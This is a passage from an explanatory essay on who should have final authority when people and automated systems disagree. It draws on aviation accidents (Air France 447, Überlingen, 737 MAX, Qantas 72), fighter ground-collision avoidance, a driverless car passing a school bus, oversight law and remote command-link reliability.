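Seniority alone does not explain the 2023 loss. In February 2015, another MQ-9 suffered a starter-generator failure. Its crew held it over international waters as its battery voltage slowly fell, and they could not guarantee full control during a landing. According to the U.S. Air Force board, they flew it into the sea on the orders of the commander of the region's air forces. The board attributed that crash to the generator, not the order. The commander made one decision and left the crew to carry it out, whereas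 the 2023 supervisor kept intervening in individual steps of a procedure that was the pilot's responsibility.

The NTSB's call for a backup pilot after Nogales is consistent with the criticism of the 2023 supervisor if the second person's main task is to read out the checklist and compare it with what the pilot is doing. At Nogales, a colleague could have pointed at the lever. The 2023 supervisor could have asked whether the pilot had set the emergency mission, but instead became a second source of orders.

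### Two pilots with two sticks

On Air France flight 447, two pilots with working controls never settled which of them was in command. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board.

The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the trouble began. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, found that he had not formally named either co-pilot as his replacement. He had implied that it was the one flying, in the right-hand seat. The co-pilot in the left-hand seat had more than twice as many flying hours and held a management job at the airline.

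Ice crystals then blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The right-hand pilot took the controls and raised the nose. The left-hand pilot noticed that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. The aircraft kept climbing until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
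|---|---|
| 0:00 | Right-hand pilot says "I have the controls" |
| 0:46 | Stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1:32 | Left-hand pilot says "controls to the left" and takes priority; the other takes it back almost immediately |
| 1:37 | Captain returns to the cockpit |
| About 3:42 | Both pilots move their sticks at once; the right-hand pilot tells the other to take over |
| 4:23 | Recordings end |

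On an A330, a pilot who takes priority makes the other stick ineffective. If neither pilot has priority, the flight computers add the two inputs together. Let +1 stand for a stick pulled fully back and −1 for one pushed fully forward. The combined command is then

s = s(left) + s(right), limited to the range from −1 to +1

If one pilot pulls fully back while the other pushes 60 per cent of the way forward, the aircraft receives a net command of 40 per cent back and raises its nose. The pilot pushing forward gets the opposite of what he wants, and he may not know why, because neither stick moves with the other.

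The BEA's account of the flight gives little support to the common claim that this summing was a cause of the crash. The BEA mentions simultaneous inputs only about 40 seconds before the end, when the aircraft was close to 10,000 feet and still deeply stalled. It thought that by the time the captain had returned, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered. The brief change of priority two minutes earlier is more revealing. Neither pilot announced that he was taking priority, and the BEA could not explain why the right-hand pilot took it back. Even a clean handover might not have saved the aircraft, because the left-hand pilot used his brief control to roll left when the aircraft needed its nose down.

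The confusion over command began earlier. The BEA concluded that leadership had passed to the more experienced pilot soon after the autopilot disconnected, though no one had formally transferred command. He gave instructions while the other pilot held the stick. He was right to ask for a descent, but his request was imprecise, and the other pilot never lowered the nose far enough to stop the climb.

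BEA's *Dual inputs* explains that aircraft with independent sidesticks have a visual and spoken warning for simultaneous inputs because each pilot has difficulty seeing what the other is doing and cannot feel it through the stick. The bureau adds that simultaneous inputs also occur with conventional controls, where they have had less attention. Connecting the two sets of controls therefore lets pilots feel a disagreement but does not prevent it.

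### A controller and a warning system

When two sources of orders cannot confer, somebody has to decide beforehand which one takes precedence. Aviation had no clear rule for one such conflict until after a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their systems coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. In this case, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. At about the same moment, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed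 TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. The German investigators found the international rules on responding to these systems ambiguous, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The guide for pilots called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably think that the controller came first. Investigators also criticised training and safety management at the Swiss company that employed the controller.

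According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a company blog post that quotes the German report, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave TCAS instructions precedence over a controller's in November 2003. Japan had asked for the same rule after two of its airliners nearly collided in 2001. It published its report on that incident eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

A rule that always put the controller first would not have prevented this collision, though it would have been just as clear. The controller had instructed only the Tupolev, so the Boeing's crew had no conflicting order and would still have followed TCAS downwards. TCAS was the better choice because it gave both crews compatible instructions. Giving it precedence means that a controller cannot overrule it even if he knows about a third aircraft or a restricted area that it does not take into account, but that is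 probably the lesser risk with seconds left before a collision.

The rule ranks two sources of instructions to a pilot, who still flies the aircraft by hand. A machine that acts on its own decision against a person's order raises further problems.

### Legal duties to provide someone who can intervene

Laws on autonomous systems increasingly require that somebody be able to step in, though they place the power with different people.

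Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output, and can bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Each of them can therefore veto a match, which avoids conflicting commands.

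The Act was originally due to apply most of these duties from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars and aircraft largely fall outside Article 14 because the EU regulates them under separate laws.

In August 2025, the US FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the sight of the people operating them. The proposal moves much of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the overall safety of its flights, and flight coordinators, who oversee particular flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Manual flying skill would matter less because the aircraft would largely fly themselves, but a coordinator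 would still have to recognise an emergency and know what the aircraft will do if the link fails. The Nogales pilot held a commercial certificate, but his training for it had not covered what the lever on the second console did.

California gives some authority to people outside the company. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has required companies running cars with nobody on board to provide a telephone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice device in each car. A firefighter standing beside the car can use the device to speak to the company's remote staff. An emergency official can also send the company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

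The firefighter can therefore demand that a car move, but still depends on the company to move it. This keeps one organisation in control of the vehicle, and strangers cannot take it over by posing as officials. But if the company loses its connection to a driverless car that is blocking a fire engine, its remote staff cannot carry out the firefighter's order to move it.

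## When the person and the machine disagree

Designers have to decide in advance what happens when a person orders one thing and the machine's program calls for another. They can let the person override the program every time, or they can build in limits that the person cannot override. Boeing and Airbus, the two largest makers of airliners, made different choices when they put computers between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail.

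### Soft limits and hard limits

Boeing (2000) said in a press release for the Farnborough Air Show that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) explains that Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Warnings go off and the controls become heavier as the pilot nears a limit, but he can push through it. He can also operate a guarded switch that gives him direct control of the aircraft.

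Airbus uses hard limits. Its *Flight envelope protection* (2023) describes computers that normally prevent the aircraft from stalling, flying too fast, pitching or banking too steeply, and overloading its structure. The computers also add engine thrust if the aircraft is low on energy. These protections survive any single system failure, but some combinations of failures remove them.

Boeing's approach guards against situations the designers did not foresee and faults in the computers. Airbus's approach guards against a frightened or confused pilot who pulls too hard and stalls or breaks the aircraft.

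The two sides argued most about the load limit. An Airbus pilot cannot pull more than 2.5 G, or 2.5 times normal gravity, although the structure's 50 per cent safety margin means it should withstand about 3.8 G. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the Air Line Pilots Association, compared the two designs in a report that Aviation Today quotes. He joked that hitting the ground does an aircraft more harm than overloading it, and he wanted a button on the stick that would allow another half G per press, up to two presses.

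His side's best example was a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985, dropping about 31,000 feet in two minutes. The crew pulled 5 G during the recovery, which tore off large parts of the tail, but they landed safely in San Francisco. John Lauber of Airbus replied that an Airbus would never have got into the dive. The 747's autopilot had held altitude while the aircraft lost speed, whereas the protections on an A340 would have let the aircraft descend to maintain its speed. Neither man could test his claim about what would have happened in the other company's aircraft.

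Some simple mechanics show when Rogers's button would help. An aircraft levelling out of a descent loses a height of roughly

h = v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

where v is its speed, γ the angle of descent, n the load in G and g the acceleration of gravity. At 250 knots (129 metres a second) and an angle of 20 degrees, the aircraft loses about 68 metres at 2.5 G and 41 metres at 3.5 G, ignoring the time it takes to reach that load. The difference is about 90 feet. In most cases where a crew flies into terrain, only 100 feet separates survival from death, according to Aviation Today. At 5 degrees, however, the button would save less than 2 metres. It helps mainly in steep dives, which Airbus's other limits are there to prevent.

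The wings must also produce the extra force. The highest load they can reach before stalling, in G, is (v/v₀)², where v₀ is the stalling speed in level flight. An airliner with a stalling speed of 130 knots must be flying at about 206 knots to reach 2.5 G and 243 knots to reach 3.5 G. Lauber warned that another half G could make a pilot who was already close to a stall actually stall. That objection weakens if the button raises only the load limit and leaves the separate stall protection on. His better argument was that there were no data from which to teach pilots when to press the button.

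He also pointed out that an Airbus pilot facing terrain can simply pull the stick fully back. The computers then find the best angle, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust, so the aircraft loses less height than it would under manual control. Lauber conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

Accident statistics do not settle the matter. Airbus claims that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, but does not explain how it calculated the figure. It also lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such systems. If the figure includes them, it is evidence for having limits of some kind, but not for hard limits in particular.

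### The 737 MAX

Boeing promised pilots final authority, and 737 MAX crews had a switch to disable the system that was pushing the nose down. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switch, but the aircraft still crashed.

The system was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one.

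Lowering the nose normally reduces the sensor's reading, which ends the correction, but a sensor stuck on a high value keeps reading high however far the nose drops. A pilot could interrupt MCAS by moving the stabiliser back with a thumb switch, but MCAS started again about five seconds after the pilot let go.

MCAS brought down a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Pilots knew little about the system before the Lion Air crash, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Regulators then ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement, but did not require formal training.

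On the Ethiopian flight, the first officer called for the cut-out switches within three minutes of take-off, and the captain agreed. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* explains that these switches disable the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Disabling the motor stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' thumb switches, which used the same motor. The stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots could now move it only by hand, using the wheels on either side of the central pedestal.

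The wheel would not turn because the aircraft was flying too fast, as The Independent reported. The pilots were pulling back on the control column to keep the nose up. This deflected the elevators at the rear of the stabiliser, and the resulting air load resisted the movement they were trying to make with the wheel. Such loads grow with the square of speed, so they are twice as great at 340 knots as at 240. The engines were making this worse because the crew had left them at a very high setting, with fan speed never below 94 per cent. Easing the column forward would have relieved the load, but it would also have let the nose drop when the aircraft was already close to the ground.

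The crew switched the motor back on to try the electric trim again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft hit the ground at about 575 mph, six minutes after take-off.

The crew noticed the problem, had the authority to act, and gave a command that the aircraft carried out. The override failed at the last of the six steps from trouble to safety, because it left them with a dangerously set stabiliser and no practical way to move it. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have stopped the unwanted commands and let the pilots keep their powered trim.

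### The dispute over the crew

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the crash to MCAS. Its statement of probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, cites repeated nose-down inputs caused by the faulty sensor reading and calls the MCAS activation "unrecoverable".

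The NTSB disagreed with that word, arguing in comments quoted by Aviation Week that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft despite the nose-down inputs. The BEA (2023) accepted the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew, especially between the failure of the sensor vane and the first activation of MCAS. According to FlightGlobal, its list of unexplained actions included failing to apply checklists, using the autopilot contrary to procedure, leaving the thrust high, and underusing the electric trim.

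National interests could have influenced the argument. Boeing is American, and Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that a US government bank completed $281 million in loan guarantees for the airline's new MAX aircraft one day before the report came out. The French investigators' criticism of the analysis carries more weight because they had less reason to protect Boeing, the main rival of the largely French Airbus.

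The two accounts conflict less if they describe different moments. Before the crew used the cut-out switches, they could have slowed down and used the thumb switches to return the stabiliser to a normal setting. Once they had cut power to the stabiliser motor at high speed with the nose trimmed down, their chances of recovering were much worse. The NTSB's view therefore seems plausible for the early part of the flight, while "unrecoverable" seems closer to the truth for the end.

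That doesn't make the override a good one, because it worked only if the pilots first corrected the trim and controlled their speed while dealing with false warnings and a system on which they had received written instructions but no required formal training. The BEA's complaint is also relevant, because an investigation that does not explain why two pilots missed these steps cannot show how likely another crew would be to miss them.

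### Qantas flight 72

A false angle-of-attack reading also caused an Airbus to pitch down, even though it had three sensors and computers that compared their readings. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs the accident.

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data units, which supply the flight computers with speed, altitude and angle of attack, began sending brief false values. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. He received contradictory stall and overspeed warnings, and his display fluctuated while the first officer's display and the standby instruments remained steady, so he stopped relying on his own display.

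Two minutes later the computers pitched the aircraft nose-down. The captain pulled back at once, but his stick had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft dropped 150 feet in that time, and 690 feet in all before it began climbing back to its cruising altitude. The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and again the stick initially had no effect.

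The computers had a sensible-looking method for dealing with bad readings:

1. They compared the three sensors 25 times a second, and normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value of the three, they ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a sensor stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its data for the rest of the flight.
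4. After the 1.2 seconds, they took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 for a single sample, without step 2's check and without the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

A short spike triggered the 1.2-second wait but ended too soon for the computers to reject the sensor. If another spike arrived exactly as the wait ended, the computers used it directly in the calculation. The false spikes read 50.6 degrees, so if the true angle was 2 degrees, the average of the two sensors would have been about 26. The computers responded as they would to an approaching stall.

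Using the middle value of the three sensors would have kept the spike out. Airbus had decided against this because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The design that avoided this problem left the system vulnerable to a rare fault in a single sensor.

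Peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment all missed the problem. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. One case in that time is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the range that the certification rules allowed for a failure causing serious injury to a small proportion of those on board. The ATSB also thought this fault was very unlikely to cause a worse outcome. Each nose-down command was short, and the captain regained control soon afterwards. On the 737 MAX, the nose-down commands returned each time the pilots countered them.

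By the end of the second pitch-down, the computers had lost some of their functions, and they switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain flew the rest of the way to Learmonth, in Western Australia, by hand. Airbus later redesigned the calculation.

### Taking control from a fighter pilot

The strongest case for letting a machine act against a pilot, or without one, comes from the US Air Force. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls an F-16 fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots can lose track of which way is up, concentrate on a target for too long, or faint when a hard turn drains the blood from their heads. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an Air Force Research Laboratory article, Weber (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

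Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts probably come from different dates, since the total was 10 pilots and 9 aircraft in May 2020, according to a Lockheed Martin post reproduced by Defence Blog. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. Combined with the 75 per cent share, that would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, but the figure describes what the system should be able to do, not a comparison of death rates before and after its introduction.

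All these numbers come from organisations that developed the system, and they don't count unwanted pull-ups. A "save" is also a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, since a conscious pilot might have recovered at the last moment. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a much clearer case, in which a trainee had passed out from the force of a manoeuvre when the system pulled his aircraft up.

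Two features limit conflict between Auto GCAS and the pilot. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for its fighters, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A pilot who is flying low on purpose should therefore rarely notice it. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override it. The system needs no input from the pilot, so it can still act if he is unable to.

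### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a person gave a driverless car guidance that was worse than the car's own first response. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on a road like this one, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

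Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop, though the Waymo had at first behaved better than they did. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March 2026, and did not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

The answer was remote assistance, meaning advice to a vehicle that keeps control of its own steering and braking, so it was not strictly an override. Waymo says its cars can reject such advice. That safeguard did not help here, presumably because the car had asked about a signal it could not identify itself, and so was badly placed to tell that the answer was wrong.

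The software could not simply have worked without the assistant either. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings of school buses since the start of the school year. The January incident came a month after the recall. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB later began looking into another passing, which happened on 25 March.

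### Testing a rule of precedence

Neither of the two simple rules gives a good result in all of these cases.

| Case | If the person always wins | If the machine always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian 302 | Probably safe, if the crew can move the stabiliser | Crash |
| Qantas 72 | A shorter pitch-down and probably fewer injuries | The accident as it happened, or worse |
| F-16 with an unconscious pilot | Safe, unless his weight on the stick counts as an order | Safe |
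| F-16 with a disoriented pilot | Crash, if he resists the pull-up | Safe |
| Austin school bus | Illegal passing | The car stays put if its program favours waiting |

The Überlingen collision belongs with the disoriented pilot, since the automatic instruction was right and the human one was wrong.

For a company choosing a single rule, how often the person and the machine are each right when they disagree is more useful to know than which makes fewer mistakes overall. Suppose an airliner's stall protection intervenes wrongly once in 28 million flight hours, as on Qantas 72, and pilots wrongly fly towards a stall once in a million hours (a figure invented for illustration). The protection is then right in 28 disagreements out of 29, or about 97 per cent. Since a stall can kill everyone on board, hard limits look like an excellent choice.

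Evidence of a fault changes the odds. Suppose contradictory warnings like those on Qantas 72 accompany every false intervention but only one in a thousand correct ones. When these warnings appear, the odds that the machine is right fall from 28 to 1 to 0.028 to 1, a probability of less than 3 per cent. The captain had this kind of evidence two minutes before the first pitch-down. A rule that always gives the same side the final say cannot take it into account.

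Authority can instead depend on the condition of the machine. Airbus computers, for example, drop some protections after certain failures. The drawback is that pilots lose these protections just as their work becomes harder, as on Air France flight 447, when the computers dropped the stall protection along with the autopilot. Handing control to the person whenever the machine's condition is in doubt assumes that the person is ready for it, and Bainbridge's work gives good reason to question that assumption.

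Another approach is to limit how much damage either side can do before the other can respond. Boeing eventually changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to counter it with the column. With those limits, a false reading would alarm the crew, but they could correct its effects. Which side has formal precedence also matters less, because a wrong decision by the machine no longer compounds.

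For the school bus, the more cautious order could win, whoever gives it. Let q be the chance that the bus's signals are active, H the harm to be expected from passing it when they are, and c the cost of waiting. The car should pass only if

qH < c

If H is a thousand times c, q must be below 0.1 per cent. Suppose the car estimates a 50 per cent chance that the signals are active, and the assistant wrongly answers "No" to one active signal in a hundred. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 1 per cent, ten times the limit. One person's answer should therefore be enough to keep the car stopped, but the car should need a second opinion or a clear view of the folded stop arms before moving off. The car can't wait indefinitely behind a broken-down bus, but getting a second answer would take only seconds.

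This rule is harder to apply to aircraft because no single action is always the cautious one. Lowering the nose is the right response to a stall, but it also caused the Ethiopian aircraft to crash.

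## How the command link works and fails

A rule about whose order takes precedence has no effect if the order never reaches the machine. A remote operator depends on the command link to send orders and to receive the pictures and readings she needs to decide what to do.

### One command and its confirmation

Suppose a remote pilot wants her drone to turn due west, and enters a heading of 270 degrees.

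1. Her console turns the entry into a short digital message and adds the time and a code that identifies the console.
2. The message queues with other traffic. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which sets international standards for links to remotely piloted civil aircraft, ranks flight-control messages first, ahead of urgent collision-avoidance data and conversations with air traffic control.
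3. A transmitter sends the message to the aircraft, either directly or through satellites and ground networks.
4. The aircraft's receiver checks that the message is intact, recent and from the right console.
5. The flight computer turns the aircraft until it points west.
6. The aircraft transmits its new heading, which appears on the pilot's display.

ICAO ranks flight safety readings fourth, so on a crowded link the confirmation may take longer than the command did.

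Many systems also send a receipt as soon as a message arrives. The receipt confirms that the fourth step worked, but the operator has to see the new heading to know that the aircraft turned. If a relay on the park keeper's mower had stuck shut, the mower could have sent a receipt for her stop command while its blades kept turning.

If no confirmation comes, the operator can't tell whether the command or the confirmation was lost. Suppose the mower's radio delivers 95 per cent of messages in each direction, and the failures are independent. The keeper presses stop and receives a confirmation about 90 per cent of the time. When she receives nothing, there is a 49 per cent chance that the command arrived and only the confirmation was lost.

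Extra receipts do not remove the doubt, because whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two armies that must agree on a time to attack by sending messengers through enemy territory. In practice, a console repeats the command until it gets an answer. This is safe for a stop command or "fly heading 270", which have the same effect if they arrive twice. But if "turn left 10 degrees" arrives twice, the aircraft turns 20 degrees.

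### Delay, availability, continuity and integrity

ICAO lists four ways in which a link can fall short: too much delay, or inadequate availability, continuity or integrity. It does not define them one by one, but aviation engineers generally use them in these senses:

| Measure | Meaning | Failure on the park mower |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time a message takes to arrive | The stop command arrives after the mower has cut the hose |
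| Availability | Probability that the link is working when someone needs it | The keeper presses stop during an outage |
| Continuity | Probability that a working link lasts until an exchange is complete | The link drops between the command and its confirmation |
| Integrity | Probability that a message arrives without an undetected error | "Stop" arrives as "start", and the receiver accepts it |

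A link can have high availability and still have long outages. A link that fails once every 1,000 hours and takes six minutes to recover is unavailable 0.01 per cent of the time. So is a link that drops out for about a third of a second every hour. A pilot might not notice the short gaps, but a drone flying at 100 metres a second would travel 36 kilometres during the six-minute outage.

### The international rules

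ICAO's standards set out when a pilot should stop waiting for a link to recover. An interruption starts a countdown called the lost link decision time. If the link recovers before the countdown ends, the flight continues normally. Otherwise, the aircraft enters the lost link state and starts its fallback behaviour. Even if the signal then returns, the pilot has to take a deliberate action to resume normal control.

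When an aircraft loses its command signal, a countdown runs before it takes its emergency route. A very short countdown would send it onto that route whenever the signal faded for a moment, while a long one leaves it flying without supervision. At 100 metres a second, it travels a kilometre in ten seconds. ICAO sets no figure and requires only that the countdown suit the airspace.

Several of the standards bear on the Nogales crash. Only the pilot may end the link or authorise someone else to end it, so a satellite or network company may not deliberately cut it without the pilot's consent. The console's design must also prevent the pilot from ending it by accident. ICAO accepts that ending a link on purpose can sometimes make a flight safer, which is what the Nogales pilot was trying to do. Before a handover, the new console must confirm that its link is good enough. The second console at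 Nogales would probably have passed that check, because its link worked and the problem was its lever.

An automatic monitor must alert the pilot if transmission or reception stops at either end, or if the monitor itself fails. The alert for monitor failure addresses Bainbridge's question of who notices when an alarm is broken, as long as whatever disabled the monitor has not also disabled the alert.

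The link standards are due to apply from 26 November 2026, but they rely on a companion set, Annex 6 Part IV, for matters such as government oversight of link providers. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* gives the same starting date for Annex 6 Part IV. However, Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, writes that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing it to November 2030. Diotalevi represents air traffic controllers on the ICAO panel that drafts these rules. If the ICAO Council accepts this, the link standards could apply four years before some of the rules they depend on.

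They also lack numbers. The ITU, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, describes ICAO's plan for a "required" level of link performance covering availability, continuity, integrity and time. Diotalevi reports that ICAO is still working out the values and has agreed to publish an initial set for particular situations, especially flights over the high seas. Its first step was to check whether current distances between aircraft allow for the delay a link adds. Diotalevi thinks remotely piloted aircraft may well need more space, particularly near airports, which would undermine the panel's assumption that controllers could handle them like any other traffic. The UK Civil Aviation Authority leaves each operator to define the integrity and availability its flights need.

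### The chance of losing the link

Suppose a link has a 0.001 chance of failing in any hour. The chance that it fails at least once in t hours is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^t

which is about 1 per cent for a ten-hour flight and 3 per cent for a thirty-hour one. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly for ten hours has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. An operator with one drone may therefore see a lost link as a freak event, while a large company has to plan for it as routine.

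The formula gives every hour the same risk of link failure. But links fail more often at the edge of radio range or behind hills, and sometimes the fault that makes the operator want to intervene also breaks the link.

A second link helps a great deal if its failures are independent of the first's. Two independent links that each have a 0.001 chance of failing in an hour would both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. But if 5 per cent of failures disable both links together, they would both fail about once in 20,000 hours, fifty times as often. At Nogales, the aircraft lost both its ground radio link and its satellite link because its engine had stopped.

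### Two Predators that vanished

On 13 May 2009, an MQ-1B Predator supporting Operation Enduring Freedom, the American-led campaign centred on Afghanistan, lost its return link, which carried data from the aircraft to the ground control station. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) says that the crew tried and failed to restore the link. The aircraft, worth about $3.9 million, never returned to base, and nobody located a crash site. Investigators could not determine the cause, but they ruled out weather, icing, crew performance, lack of fuel and maintenance problems.

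When only the return link fails, commands may still be reaching the aircraft, but the crew can no longer see its height, heading or surroundings. This makes it hard to decide whether to send any. A turn that was safe a minute ago could now take the aircraft into a mountain. The crew also can't tell whether the aircraft has stopped transmitting because its radio has failed or because it has crashed. Air Combat Command does not specify whether the outward link was working in this case.

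In the other case, the crew lost both directions of the link at once. On 4 September 2017, an MQ-1B was flying normally at 13,000 feet in the Middle East or Central Asia, about 16 hours into its mission. A new crew took over in the same ground cockpit and lost the video and command link within a minute. According to the United States Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the crew worked through the emergency checklist without success. They also asked radar controllers and a nearby fighter to look for the aircraft around its last known position and along its emergency route. Neither detected it with certainty, and nobody found the wreckage.

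The timing gives some reason to suspect the crew change. If the link had been equally likely to fail in any minute of those 16 hours, the chance of it failing in that particular minute was about 1 in 960. But that figure overstates the evidence, because investigators would also have found other moments suspicious, such as the minute after a turn or a change of altitude. Maintenance staff found nothing wrong with the cockpit, analysts found no malfunction in its data logs, and both crew members had roughly 2,000 hours on the MQ-1B.

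The board gave the cause as a lost link that the crew could not restore "for unknown reasons". The lost link marks when the crew lost control, but it doesn't explain the loss of the aircraft, because the aircraft should have flown its preset emergency route without a link. Either the emergency route also failed, or one fault on board disabled both the link and the aircraft. The wreckage could have shown which of these happened, but it was missing.

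### Delay in driverless cars

A command can arrive too late even if the link never drops. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how long messages took to travel between their vehicles and the remote staff who advise them. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives their answers, which are for one direction only. The last column below shows how far a car travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph) would go in the time it takes to send an image to the remote assistant and receive a reply. The distances assume equal delays in both directions, except for Motional's.

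| Company | One-way delay | Distance travelled during both journeys |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual | 100–140 ms | 4–6 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 20 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 6 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | 10 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | 8 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 13 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

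Waymo's overseas assistants work in the Philippines. The company argued that distance matters less than network quality, and the senator's office replied that Waymo's own figures undermine this. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so it needs at least 60 milliseconds to cross the roughly 12,000 kilometres from the Philippines to the south-western United States. Distance therefore probably accounts for around half of the 100-millisecond difference in delay between Waymo's two groups of staff, and the network for the rest.

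These delays are short compared with the time a person needs to understand a picture and answer a question about it. If an assistant takes three seconds to answer, cutting the delay from 250 to 150 milliseconds each way shortens the exchange by only about 6 per cent. In an emergency with one second left, the answer would arrive too late with either delay.

Delay matters far more to someone who steers a car remotely, because she keeps correcting the car's path using an old picture. Like Bainbridge's inexperienced plant operator, she may overcorrect before she sees the effect of her last action. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla told the office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. With a 300-millisecond delay in each direction, a car at 10 mph moves less than 3 metres before a correction takes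 effect, compared with 12 metres at 45 mph.

No research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous, according to the senator's office. Each company in effect sets its own limit. The spread of figures is weaker evidence of serious risk than the office suggests, because a stationary car that needs advice about a road closure can wait several seconds. A single limit for every kind of advice would therefore make little sense. It would be more useful to limit how old an image can be by the time a moving car acts on advice based on it.

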